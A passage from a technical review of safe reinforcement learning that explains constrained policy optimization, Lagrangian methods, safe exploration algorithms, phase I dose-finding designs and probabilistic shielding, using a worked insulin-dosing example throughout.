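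They propose making the multiplier, λ, part of the state instead. During training, the policy receives λ as an extra input and learns how to act at many different values of it. In use, λ continues to update from the costs that occur, and the policy changes its behaviour accordingly. They tested this on a task where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements.

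Their guarantee covers an average over unlimited time, so it suits one patient who uses a pump for years better than a series of short treatments. If the multiplier carried over from one patient to the next, a patient's dose would depend on whether earlier patients had low blood sugar.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates a multiplier after training, over a series of episodes on a new task. On average, the multiplier peaked within the first three episodes in navigation and speed-limit tasks, and around the tenth in a simpler grid task, then slowly declined. It needed an upper bound, which the researchers set for each environment based on trial runs.

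### Constrained Policy Optimization

An algorithm can try to satisfy the limit at every update, rather than raising a penalty after violations occur. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, CPO. It makes small changes to the policy and accepts only those it predicts will keep the cost within the limit.

The prediction uses the *cost advantage* of an action, which is how much more future cost the action brings than the current policy would on average in the same state. Averaging the cost advantage over the states the new policy would visit would give the exact change in cost, but the learner has data only from the current policy, so CPO averages over that policy's states instead. The error is small if the two policies behave almost alike and grows as they diverge. For example, a policy that gives more insulin will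 take patients to lower glucose levels than the existing data contains.

CPO therefore also limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update. It measures this by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over states. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after the update satisfies

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

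Here d is the cost limit, δ is the largest permitted average KL divergence, and γ is the discount factor. The new policy's actions have an average cost advantage in each state, and ε is the largest absolute value of that average over all states.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε. If the new policy's actions change expected future lows by 0.001 in the worst-affected state, the bound allows 1.4 expected discounted lows above the limit. If the limit is 0.10, that excess is fourteen times the limit. If the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches about 0.07. Shortening the horizon by setting γ = 0.9 reduces the factor from 1,400 to about 13. Reducing δ also tightens the bound, but it slows training, and dividing δ by 100 divides the square-root factor by only 10.

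The bound describes a worst case, and actual violations may be far smaller. Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that would never break the limit if it started from a policy that already met it. They did not use it because its steps would be too small to be practical.

The working algorithm departs from the theory in other ways too. It approximates reward and cost as linear near the current policy and the KL divergence as quadratic, which makes each update quick to solve. It calculates the multiplier from scratch for each update and shortens the step if the sampled data suggest that it would break the limit. When no permitted step exists, it ignores reward and only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost.

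"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested CPO on simulated robots that earned reward for running in a circle or collecting apples while avoiding forbidden areas or bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit. Training with a multiplier usually met the limit in the end, but the cost often went too high or too low on the way. In one task, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, around update 350, and then the cost rose faster than the multiplier could increase. In two simpler tasks, a starting multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the reward. In the four-legged robot's circle task, a fixed penalty of 1 led to huge costs, while a penalty of 5 kept the robot from ever earning any reward.

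Several later algorithms keep the idea but simplify the calculation. PCPO first takes a step that improves reward, then projects the policy back to the nearest one that meets the limit. FOCOPS computes the ideal new action probabilities and trains the network to match them, using only first derivatives. IPO adds a barrier term to the objective, which grows steeply as the cost nears the limit. Stooke and colleagues note that barrier methods achieve less than the best reward and typically have to start from a policy that already meets the limit.

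Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by trial and error under a limit on expected cost. By their count, twelve have no theoretical safety guarantee, including CPO and the PID method. Five are guaranteed to be safe once training has converged, and one is guaranteed to be safe during training as well. CPO does have a bound, but it covers the exact update, which the working algorithm only approximates.

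### How well trained policies keep to their limits

CPO's early advantage did not last. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that became a standard benchmark. A robot crosses an open floor towards a series of goals, and contact with randomly placed hazards adds cost. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple multiplier methods matched or outperformed CPO in the Safety Gym comparison. Achiam co-wrote the CPO paper as well as both of these later papers, so the finding did not come from a rival group.

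Stooke and colleagues found that multiplier methods produced costs that oscillated, or overshot the limit and settled slowly, in most Safety Gym environments. A faster integral term reduced the swings but also lowered the reward, because the multiplier kept jumping between extremes. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of settings and kept the reward fairly high. They averaged only four runs for each setting in these comparisons.

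In tests on a simulated car, *Saute RL* (2022) could not reproduce the PID method's advantage over an ordinary multiplier. Even after considerable tuning, the difference was not significant. The paper also reported how the car's costs varied between episodes during training, which averages hide.

| Method | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
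| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Multiplier with a CVaR limit | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID method had the lowest average cost of the three methods that limit the average, but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, more than with no safety limit. Sauté includes the remaining allowed cost in the state and is designed to keep every episode within the limit, a stricter goal than limiting the average. The comparison comes from the Sauté paper. Task scores hardly varied between methods, so on this task at least, limiting the cost of every episode did not reduce performance much.

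In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the persistent oscillations and frequent violations in both ordinary and PID Lagrangian methods to sensitivity to parameter settings and delayed reactions. They replace the PID rule with active disturbance rejection, another technique from control engineering, and report up to 74% fewer violations and up to 67% lower average cost. These are their best results, so the typical improvement may be smaller.

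How much the settings matter depends partly on units. In the dosing example, the right multiplier is 40 hours per low. If the reward counted minutes instead, the right multiplier would be 2,400, and one rising at the same speed would take 60 times as long to get there. Stooke and colleagues found that multiplying or dividing rewards by 10 greatly changed how training progressed. Rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient made the learning curves almost identical across reward scales.

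*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and recorded the largest value up to which the average return stayed above 75% of its unpenalised level. That value was 1 in the grid task, 10 in two other tasks and 30 in the remaining two, so a multiplier that works in one task can reduce the return in another by a quarter or more.

Automatic updates still need tuning, because someone has to choose the multiplier's starting value and step size. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, warns that large values can lead to low reward and small ones to violations. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) note that how well these methods work depends crucially on the multiplier, and that there is little evidence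 on how robust the automatic updates are. This lack of evidence is surprising, since *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) calls the Lagrangian approach dominant among methods that learn without a model of the environment. The same paper warns that algorithms that reuse old experience give biased estimates of future values. If the multiplier relies on a cost estimate that is too low, it will fall when it should rise.

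### Language models

The same method can train chatbots. Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, since a helpful answer to a dangerous question may be harmful. Wachi and colleagues cite Safe RLHF, introduced by Dai and colleagues in 2023, as a representative way to balance them. It collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, trains a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second, and uses a multiplier to keep the average predicted harm below a limit. Because the limit applies to the average over training prompts, harmless answers to common questions can offset a few very harmful ones. The cost model may also miss unfamiliar kinds of harm.

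### What the buyer gets

When a hospital buys a policy trained this way, the developer's claim covers only average cost in the training environment. If the developer averaged over the last hundred rounds of training, the claim may not describe the delivered policy, because the average may combine policies that exceed the limit with policies that stay below it. The hospital should ask for results from the final policy, with its weights frozen, on new episodes.

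Those tests should also use the policy as it will run, which usually means with its randomness switched off. Suppose training ends with a dosing policy that gives the strong dose 51% of the time. Its expected lows are 0.102, very close to the limit. Without the randomness, it always takes the more probable action, which is the strong dose, and expected lows rise to 0.20.

A small test can also make a policy that exceeds the limit appear to meet it. Suppose a policy gives three strong doses, for 0.15 expected lows, and the developer tests it on 100 simulated patients. It has about an 11% chance of producing ten lows or fewer, and so of appearing to meet the limit. Training adjusts the multiplier using estimates that are just as noisy. With batches of 100 episodes, a policy that gives two strong doses, which puts it exactly at the limit, can easily appear to have anywhere from 0.04 to 0.16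 expected lows.

Ten thousand test episodes would nearly eliminate this error, but only for the simulated patients. The result would not apply to a hospital whose patients have lows more often after a strong dose than the simulated patients do.

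## Limiting harm while the policy learns

Training a policy on real patients would avoid the mismatch with simulated ones, but its mistakes would affect those patients. Safe exploration methods therefore apply the safety limit during learning.

No method can limit harm during learning without prior knowledge. A learner that knows nothing about an untried action can find out whether it is harmful only by trying it. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call the problem "hopeless" without assumptions, since the learner would not even know where to start. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, give the example of a safety measure that can jump suddenly, so a state may be unsafe even if all its neighbours are safe. Every method therefore relies on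 assumptions, and its guarantee holds only if they are true.

### What it takes to show that a dose is safe

Suppose the learner in the dosing example gives n strong doses and sees no lows. If the true risk is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Strong doses without a low | 95% upper bound on the risk |
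|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The learner must give 59 strong doses without causing a low to bring the bound just below 5%. If the true risk is 5%, those 59 doses will cause about three lows on average, and the chance of seeing none is less than 5%. A single low raises the requirement to 93 doses. Even a dose with a 1% risk has a 45% chance of causing at least one low in 59 tries.

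Safe exploration methods reduce the number of risky trials by using knowledge from elsewhere, such as the effects of similar doses or the record of a treatment already in use. Shields used during training also need such knowledge. Learning from hospital records avoids new trials altogether.

### Keeping a way back

Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the learner can eventually undo any mistake. This assumption fails when a mistake can be permanent, as when a helicopter crashes or a patient falls into a coma. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) instead requires the learner to keep the ability to return to a home state with at least a chosen probability δ, such as 0.98.

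Their learner starts with a *belief*, a probability for each model of the environment that might be true. Somebody may stop the exploration at a random time T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

E[ P(return home from s_T) ] ≥ δ

where the expectation covers both the belief and chance events during exploration. The same return policy has to serve for every model that might be true. Suppose an overdose has two possible antidotes, only one of which works, and there is time to try only one. A rescue certainly exists, but a doctor who doesn't know which antidote to use has only a 50% chance of finding it.

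Planning with the average of the possible models can also be dangerous. Suppose a single antidote either always works in this patient or never does, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt has an independent 50% chance of working, so repeated attempts almost certainly succeed. In reality, if the first attempt fails, all the others will too, so the chance of rescue is 50% regardless of the number of attempts.

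Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact answer for large problems. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can check efficiently. It plans with the average model but penalizes each action for safety according to how uncertain its outcome is. It first finds the best return policy, then solves a constrained MDP for the exploration policy. In a small grid test, the penalty was about twice as large as necessary, so the learner was more cautious than δ required.

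They also simulated a rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The score below is the reduction in uncertainty about the height map, measured as entropy.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to meet the 0.98 requirement only in the average model did just as badly. A guaranteed return was impossible on this terrain.

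The 0.98 doesn't cover the whole run, because Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm replans after every step and, as Turchetta and colleagues note, aims for safety at each iteration rather than over all of them together. In medicine, the requirement also doesn't limit the number of lows, since a patient who recovers after staff treat a low has "returned". Moldovan and Abbeel's framework can instead limit the chance of leaving a predefined safe set, but somebody has to know that set in advance.

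### Growing a safe set

Sui and colleagues based their SafeOpt algorithm on the observation that similar doses usually have similar effects. In medicine, they applied it to electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where a good choice of electrodes activates the leg muscles and a bad one can be painful. The algorithm looks for the setting x with the highest muscle response f(x), without ever trying a setting whose response is below a threshold h.

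SafeOpt makes two assumptions about the smoothness of the response. The first is that the response changes by at most L for each unit of distance between settings, where L is called a *Lipschitz constant*. The second is that the response can be modeled with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Given noisy measurements, the Gaussian process provides an estimate μ(x) of the response at every setting x and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near settings already tried and large far from them.

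1. Start with at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. For every setting, calculate the interval μ(x) ± √β σ(x), where β controls the level of caution. Keep only the part that overlaps all earlier intervals for that setting. Call its lower end l(x) and its upper end u(x).
3. Add a new setting x′ to the safe set if some safe setting x satisfies l(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h.
4. Within the safe set, mark the settings that might be the best, and those where a result as high as u(x) would allow the set to grow.
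5. Try the marked setting with the widest interval, add the result to the data, and return to step 2.
6. Stop when every marked interval is narrower than the accuracy required.

If the assumptions hold and β is large enough, every setting the algorithm tries is safe with a chosen high probability. With the same probability, the algorithm finds nearly the best setting it can reach through the growing safe set. A better setting may lie beyond a band of unsafe ones, but no safe algorithm with the same knowledge could reach it.

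Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on data from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, covering 126 electrode configurations. An ordinary optimiser soon chose unsafe configurations, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set. However, they had fitted the Gaussian process to the experimental data, an advantage that a learner starting on a new patient would not have.

SafeOpt treats each trial separately, so it suits a one-off choice better than a series of doses that build on one another. Turchetta and colleagues extended it to MDPs in SafeMDP. The learner may enter a new state only if the data show that the state is safe and the learner can both reach it from the current safe set and return by a safe route. Only the safety of each state has to be learned, because SafeMDP assumes that the effect of every action is known and deterministic, which is reasonable for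 a rover on a map but not for a patient.

In a simulated 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, a rover using SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground in 525 iterations. When it was not required to keep a way back, the rover quickly got stuck. Without the safety threshold, it crossed the edge of a crater and tried an unsafe move. When it followed both rules but did not seek out states that would enlarge the safe set, it stayed safe but explored much less.

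### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

An insulin calculation shows the effect of a wrong Lipschitz constant. Suppose a patient's glucose falls to a minimum of 130 mg/dL after 4 units of insulin, and each further unit in fact lowers that minimum by 50 mg/dL. The learner must keep glucose at 70 mg/dL or above.

| Assumed largest drop per unit | Highest dose certified as safe | Actual lowest glucose at that dose |
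|---|---|---|
| 30 mg/dL | 6 units | 30 mg/dL |
| 50 mg/dL | 5.2 units | 70 mg/dL |
| 120 mg/dL | 4.5 units | 105 mg/dL |

If the constant is set too low, the algorithm certifies a dose that could put the patient in a coma. Setting it too high makes the algorithm reject safe doses, and it may stop expanding the set of doses it considers safe.

If glucose readings at two doses differ by more than the constant allows, after accounting for noise, the constant is too low. At 5 units, for example, the predicted glucose would be at least 100 mg/dL but the measured value would be 80, which is still in range. However, SafeOpt chooses the dose with the widest confidence interval, which is often at the edge of the safe set. If it goes straight to 6 units, the first sign of the error is a reading of 30 mg/dL. A trial should therefore increase doses in small steps even when the algorithm permits larger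 ones.

Measurements that fall outside their predicted intervals more often than they should are another warning sign. The absence of warnings is weaker evidence, because the data come only from the region the algorithm already considers safe, and a sudden change just beyond that region may not show up in them.

SafeOpt's intervals also depend on the *RKHS norm* of the safety function, which measures how large and wiggly the function is compared with functions that are typical under the Gaussian process. A user who assumes too small a norm gets intervals that are too narrow. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that reasonable prior knowledge rarely provides a bound on this norm. They report that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical intervals with rules of thumb, which voids the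 guarantee.

The temptation is easy to understand from the original formula, which Sui and colleagues and Turchetta and colleagues share:

β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ)

B is the bound on the squared norm, t is the number of measurements, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and γ measures how much can be learned about the function from the data. With δ at 5% and γ at only 1, the first interval extends about 90 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so the safe set would hardly grow. In their Mars experiments, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which gives about 1.4 standard deviations, and tuned the Gaussian process to get both safety and good exploration. The rover stayed safe, but the theorem doesn't explain this result because it requires a much larger β.

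Newer formulas give much narrower intervals, and Fiedler and colleagues built a version of SafeOpt that uses one of these formulas, but it still needs a bound on the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a 2025 paper, cites experiments in which an invalid bound led to significant safety violations. It concludes that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot currently ensure safety in practice while they rely on such a bound.

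Researchers disagree about what to do instead. Fiedler and colleagues' algorithm LoSBO bases safety on the Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise, without using the norm. In their experiments, it stayed safe and often performed better than existing methods. For insulin, clinicians can at least discuss a Lipschitz constant, since they already estimate how far one unit lowers a patient's glucose. *PACSBO* (2024) instead estimates the norm from the data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a safety proof for an algorithm that does this, and argues that the Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Estimating either from data still requires assuming that the untried region resembles the tried one.

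### Starting from a treatment already in use

Hospitals usually already have a treatment whose risks they know. A learner can use it as a backup policy and depart from it only as far as it can while staying within the limit on harm, even if the untried action is as harmful as the data allow.

In the dosing example, the standard dose never causes a low, and the limit is 0.10 expected lows per patient. Before any trials, a strong dose might cause a low every time. Even then, the learner can give one strong dose to one patient in ten, chosen at random, because expected lows cannot exceed 0.10 per patient. As evidence comes in, the learner divides 0.10 by the upper bound on the risk of a low from a strong dose. The result is the average number of strong doses it may give each patient.

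| Evidence so far | 95% upper bound on the risk | Strong doses per patient | Average hours gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 20 strong doses, no lows | 14% | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 100 strong doses, 5 lows | 10% | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 strong doses, 50 lows | 6.3% | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Risk known to be 5% | 5% | 2.0 | 8.0 |

These bounds are valid if they are calculated only once. A learner that recalculates them after every patient needs wider bounds that hold across all the recalculations, so it would progress more slowly.

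The backup policy's own risk also counts toward the limit. If it caused 0.09 lows per patient, only 0.01 would be left for exploration, and the first strong doses could go to only one patient in a hundred.

OptPess-LP, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies this reasoning to MDPs with unknown transition probabilities. It is optimistic about reward, adding a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration, and pessimistic about cost, adding a margin to the estimated cost of those actions. It then uses a linear programme to compute the best policy for the adjusted estimates. If no policy meets the limit with the margin included, it runs the backup policy.

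*Regret* is the total reward an algorithm loses over K episodes of learning, compared with always using the best permitted policy. Earlier algorithms had regret that grew roughly as √K, but their total violation of the limit could grow at the same rate. If the designer knows a safe policy in advance, OptPess-LP keeps the √K regret and, with high probability, never violates the limit. If the designer knows only that a safe policy exists, a companion algorithm keeps the total violation below a fixed amount, however long learning lasts.

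In 2022, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues reduced the regret with DOPE, an algorithm that is also optimistic about the transition probabilities. Its regret grows as S√(AK), compared with √(S³AK) for OptPess-LP, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Both figures omit logarithms and factors such as episode length. DOPE also avoids violations during learning, and it is the only trial-and-error method for expected cost that Wachi and colleagues credit with a guarantee during training. For caps at every step, seven of the eight algorithms in their survey have such a guarantee, including SafeMDP.

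"No violations" means that every policy used during learning keeps its *expected* cost within the limit, so in the dosing example one patient in ten may still have low blood glucose. The regret bound is also weak for problems of realistic size. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and rewards of at most 1 per step, S√(AK)/K is still above 3 after a million episodes. A controller that stores four hours of glucose readings has far more than 1,000 possible states.

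Larger problems need a model that generalises between states. *ActSafe* (2025), by As, Sukhija and colleagues, learns a probabilistic model of the environment. Where the model is uncertain, ActSafe plans optimistically but applies the safety limit pessimistically. If the environment is smooth enough and the model's uncertainty is accurate, ActSafe provably stays safe during learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. The practical version uses neural networks and can learn from camera images. It performed well on difficult simulated exploration tasks and kept to the safety limits, but nobody has proved that a neural network's uncertainty estimates are accurate enough for the theorem to apply. Goodall and colleagues describe a shield that uses a Gaussian process model.

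### Dose-finding trials

Medicine has practised safe exploration for much longer than computer science. In a phase I cancer trial, researchers give a new drug to a small number of patients to find the *maximum tolerated dose*, usually the highest dose at which the chance of a serious side effect stays below a target such as 30%. They accept this risk, which would be too high for insulin, because these patients are often very ill and have few other options. They assume that a low starting dose is safe and that toxicity rises with the dose.

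The starting dose usually comes from animal studies, which can be misleading. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received an antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of the dose that had appeared safe in animals. All six suffered a severe immune reaction and organ failure, though they survived. Staff had given the infusions only about ten minutes apart, so all six volunteers had received the antibody before the first reaction appeared.

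The traditional way to increase the dose is the *3+3 design*. Three patients receive a dose, and if none has a serious side effect, the next three get a higher one. If one of the first three does, three more receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them is affected. Escalation stops if two or more patients are affected. The rule is easy to follow, but groups this small provide little evidence. A dose that harms half of all patients has a 17% chance of passing, and one that harms 30% has a 49% chance.

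The *continual reassessment method*, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed in 1990, fits a curve of toxicity against dose to the results from all patients so far. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target. This uses the data better, but the original rule ignores how uncertain the estimate is, so it can raise the dose sharply if the first few patients happen to tolerate the drug well.

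In 1998, Babb, Rogatko and Zacks added *overdose control*. Their design gives the highest dose x that satisfies

P(maximum tolerated dose < x | data so far) ≤ α

With α at 0.25, a common choice, the model's estimated chance of an overdose must be no more than one in four. In their simulations, the design overdosed fewer patients and caused fewer toxic reactions than a version of the continual reassessment method, while estimating the maximum tolerated dose about as accurately. It also treated more patients at the best dose than the simpler up-and-down rules. The guarantee depends on the assumed curve and the prior, much as SafeOpt's depends on L and the norm.

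A cancer trial that Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer analysed in 2008 shows how little results at low doses may indicate about higher ones. Sixteen patients received between 1 and 10 mg without a dose-limiting side effect. The trial then skipped 15 and 20 mg and gave 25 mg to two patients, who both had dose-limiting side effects. Even treating the first sixteen patients as if they had all taken the same dose gives an upper bound of 17% on the rate of these side effects at the doses tried. Any conclusion about 25 mg had to come from the assumed curve relating dose to side effects. Neuenschwander and colleagues recommended using a more flexible curve and reporting the probability of overdose at each dose, so that clinicians can see the risk before they agree to an increase.

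Newer dose-finding algorithms learn about benefit as well as harm. This matters when a drug's effect levels off at higher doses, because the highest tolerable dose may cause more side effects than a lower one without working better. In 2020, Shen, Wang and colleagues introduced SEEDA, an algorithm designed to maximize the total benefit to patients in the trial while keeping toxicity within a limit with high probability. In numerical experiments with synthetic and real-world data, it found the best dose more often than established trial designs and needed fewer patients.

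## Building a shield from a known model

When a reliable model of the environment exists, a designer can calculate in advance which actions are safe and build a shield that restricts the agent to them. A dose-finding trial has to learn from its first patients because nobody has such a model of what the new drug does. Researchers first developed shields to correct the behaviour of other software while it runs, and began applying them to reinforcement learning in 2018. A shield needs a model of the environment and a rule that defines which states are unsafe. Neither depends on the reward, so the same shield can guard against unsafe actions from many different policies.

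### A game against the environment

An *absolute shield* rules out harm altogether. To build one, the designer removes the probabilities from the MDP and keeps only the possible outcomes of each action. This turns the MDP into a two-player game. The policy picks an action, then an opponent, which represents everything outside the policy's control, picks one of the possible outcomes. An action is safe only if the policy can still avoid harm afterwards, whatever the opponent does.

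The calculation works backwards from the harm:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Find the unmarked states in which every action has at least one marked outcome, and mark them too. From these states, the opponent can force harm.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.

The unmarked states form the winning region. Each has at least one action that can lead only to unmarked states, and the shield allows exactly those actions. A policy that starts in the winning region therefore never leaves it. Könighofer and colleagues note that the computation time grows linearly with the size of the game.

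Suppose that a missed meal after two strong doses in a row causes a low, whatever the next dose is, and that nothing else does. The model has four states: the last dose was standard, the last dose was strong, the last two doses were strong, and low. The algorithm first marks "low", then "last two doses strong", because the opponent can choose a missed meal. It leaves "last dose strong" unmarked because a standard dose leads back to safety. The shield therefore allows a strong dose after a standard one but blocks a second in a row, even though the low would come later, if at all. If a single strong dose followed by two missed meals also causes a low, but the model leaves this out, the shield will still allow that dose.

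In the original four-dose example, an absolute shield never allows a strong dose, even if the chance of a low is one in a million, because the game does not use probabilities. If standard doses could also cause a low, the winning region would be empty and the designer would have to relax the rule. But the designer only has to know which outcomes are possible, which helps when there is too little data to estimate how likely they are.

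### Blocking or replacing actions

A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the policy choose any action, then replaces an unsafe one with a safe one. A designer can turn a post-shield into a pre-shield by listing the actions the post-shield would leave unchanged, so the difference matters mainly for learning.

Pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Some popular algorithms, including proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-learning, have versions that do. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, but it can cause the algorithm to learn the wrong effects for an action. Suppose the policy proposes a strong dose, the shield gives a standard dose instead, and the patient gains 1 hour in range. If the algorithm records this result under "strong dose", it will wrongly learn that strong doses gain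 1 hour and never cause a low. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the shield carried out.

Replacing actions can also slow exploration. It helps to choose a replacement close to the original action, or to use the policy's second choice if that is safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) also suggests the action with the lowest risk, the safe action with the highest estimated reward, or a fixed action such as braking.

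A fixed shield and the environment together form a new MDP, so learning algorithms that converge on MDPs still converge. They often need fewer trials because they don't try unsafe actions. A very restrictive shield can increase the number of trials needed, since a learner may generalise better if it has experienced some unsafe states.

A policy trained behind a shield gets little training in avoiding the harm the shield prevents, so a hospital that removes the shield after training cannot assume the policy will be safe on its own.

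### Allowing a small risk

A *probabilistic shield* keeps the probabilities and allows actions whose risk is low enough. The designer chooses a horizon of h steps and a threshold ε. Let x(s, h) be the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps of state s, if the policy acts as safely as possible. It is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all other states when no steps remain. Otherwise,

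x(s, h) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′, h − 1)

The risk of an action a is the sum inside the minimum on the right. The shield allows a if this risk is at most ε. If no action qualifies, Pranger and Könighofer's version allows only the least risky actions.

The horizon might be the length of a treatment or the life of a battery. Over unlimited time, an event with a tiny chance at every step will almost certainly happen, so a shield without a horizon would be almost as strict as an absolute one.

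This design is flawed because it assumes the safest possible behaviour after the action, while the policy may keep taking risks. In the four-dose example, a strong dose followed by standard doses has a risk of 5%. This is below the 10% limit, so the shield allows the strong dose. The same calculation gives 5% at each later decision, so the shield allows all four strong doses, and the total risk reaches 18.5%. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same problem with a 10% limit and an action that carries a 10% risk each time. Four such actions bring the total risk to 34%.

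No threshold produces the plan with two strong doses, because the shield allows every strong dose at 5% or more and none below that. Dividing the 10% limit equally among the four decisions would keep the total risk within that limit, but the resulting 2.5% threshold would exclude all strong doses. The flaw gets worse as decisions become more frequent. With a 1% threshold, a controller that acts every five minutes could pass every check and still be very likely to cause a low within a day.

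Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge the flaw but still prefer this design to one that tracks earlier risks. They object that tracking shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and block actions because of risks the policy has already survived. The last objection has some force for an individual patient, because two strong doses that caused no low are no longer a danger. But the limit applies across all patients, and 9.75% of them will have had a low by then. If the rest receive two more strong doses, the total will exceed 10%.

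### Spending a violation budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem by adding a number q to the state. This violation budget is the probability of harm that the policy may still spend in the rest of the episode. Whenever the policy acts, it also chooses a budget q′ for each state that could come next. The choice must satisfy two conditions:

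Σ P(s′ | s, a) q′(s′) ≤ q

q′(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every next state s′

Here β(s′) is the smallest probability of harm that any policy could achieve from s′. The first condition keeps the average of the next budgets from exceeding the current one. The second stops the policy from giving a state a budget that no policy could meet. In an unsafe state, β is 1 because the harm has already happened.

In the dosing example, the budget starts at 0.10. A strong dose causes a low with probability 0.05, which requires a budget of 1, so the budget after no low must satisfy

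0.05 × 1 + 0.95 q′ ≤ 0.10

The largest possible q′ is 0.0526. The same calculation gives the budget after a second strong dose.

| Strong doses so far, with no low | Budget left | May the next dose be strong? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.0526 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0028 | With a probability of at most 5.5% |

A third strong dose would use 0.05 of the risk budget, but only 0.0028 is left. The policy can still give that dose with probability p, as long as 0.05p is at most 0.0028. The largest allowed p brings the total risk to exactly 10%. A standard dose uses none of the budget, so a policy that starts with two standard doses still has the full budget for the last two doses.

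The shield limits the chance of having at least one low, so later lows don't count toward that limit. After the first low, the budget is therefore 1 and the shield allows any action, including more strong doses.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that chooses actions based on the current state and budget keeps the total risk within the limit, both during and after training. The policy needs no other memory because the budget stores everything relevant about past risks. If β is exact, the best of these policies also earns at least as much reward as any other policy that meets the limit.

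For large models, the designer can only approximate β. If the approximation is too low, the policy could enter a state with a budget that no treatment can stay within. The usual method, value iteration, starts at 0 and approaches β from below, so stopping it early is unsafe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also calculates an upper bound. As this bound approaches the true β, the best achievable reward approaches the optimum, provided that some policy keeps the risk strictly below the limit.

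The tests used six simulated tasks, the largest with about 100,000 states, and limits on the chance of harm between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training and earned close to the maximum reward in four grid tasks. CPO and a Lagrange multiplier method also appeared to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward in every task. The comparison favours the shield because it had a model of the dangers from the start, while the other two methods had to discover them. Shielding considerably slowed learning in two tasks where the direct route led through lava and the learner had to find a safer path.

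### Why a shield cannot allow every safe policy

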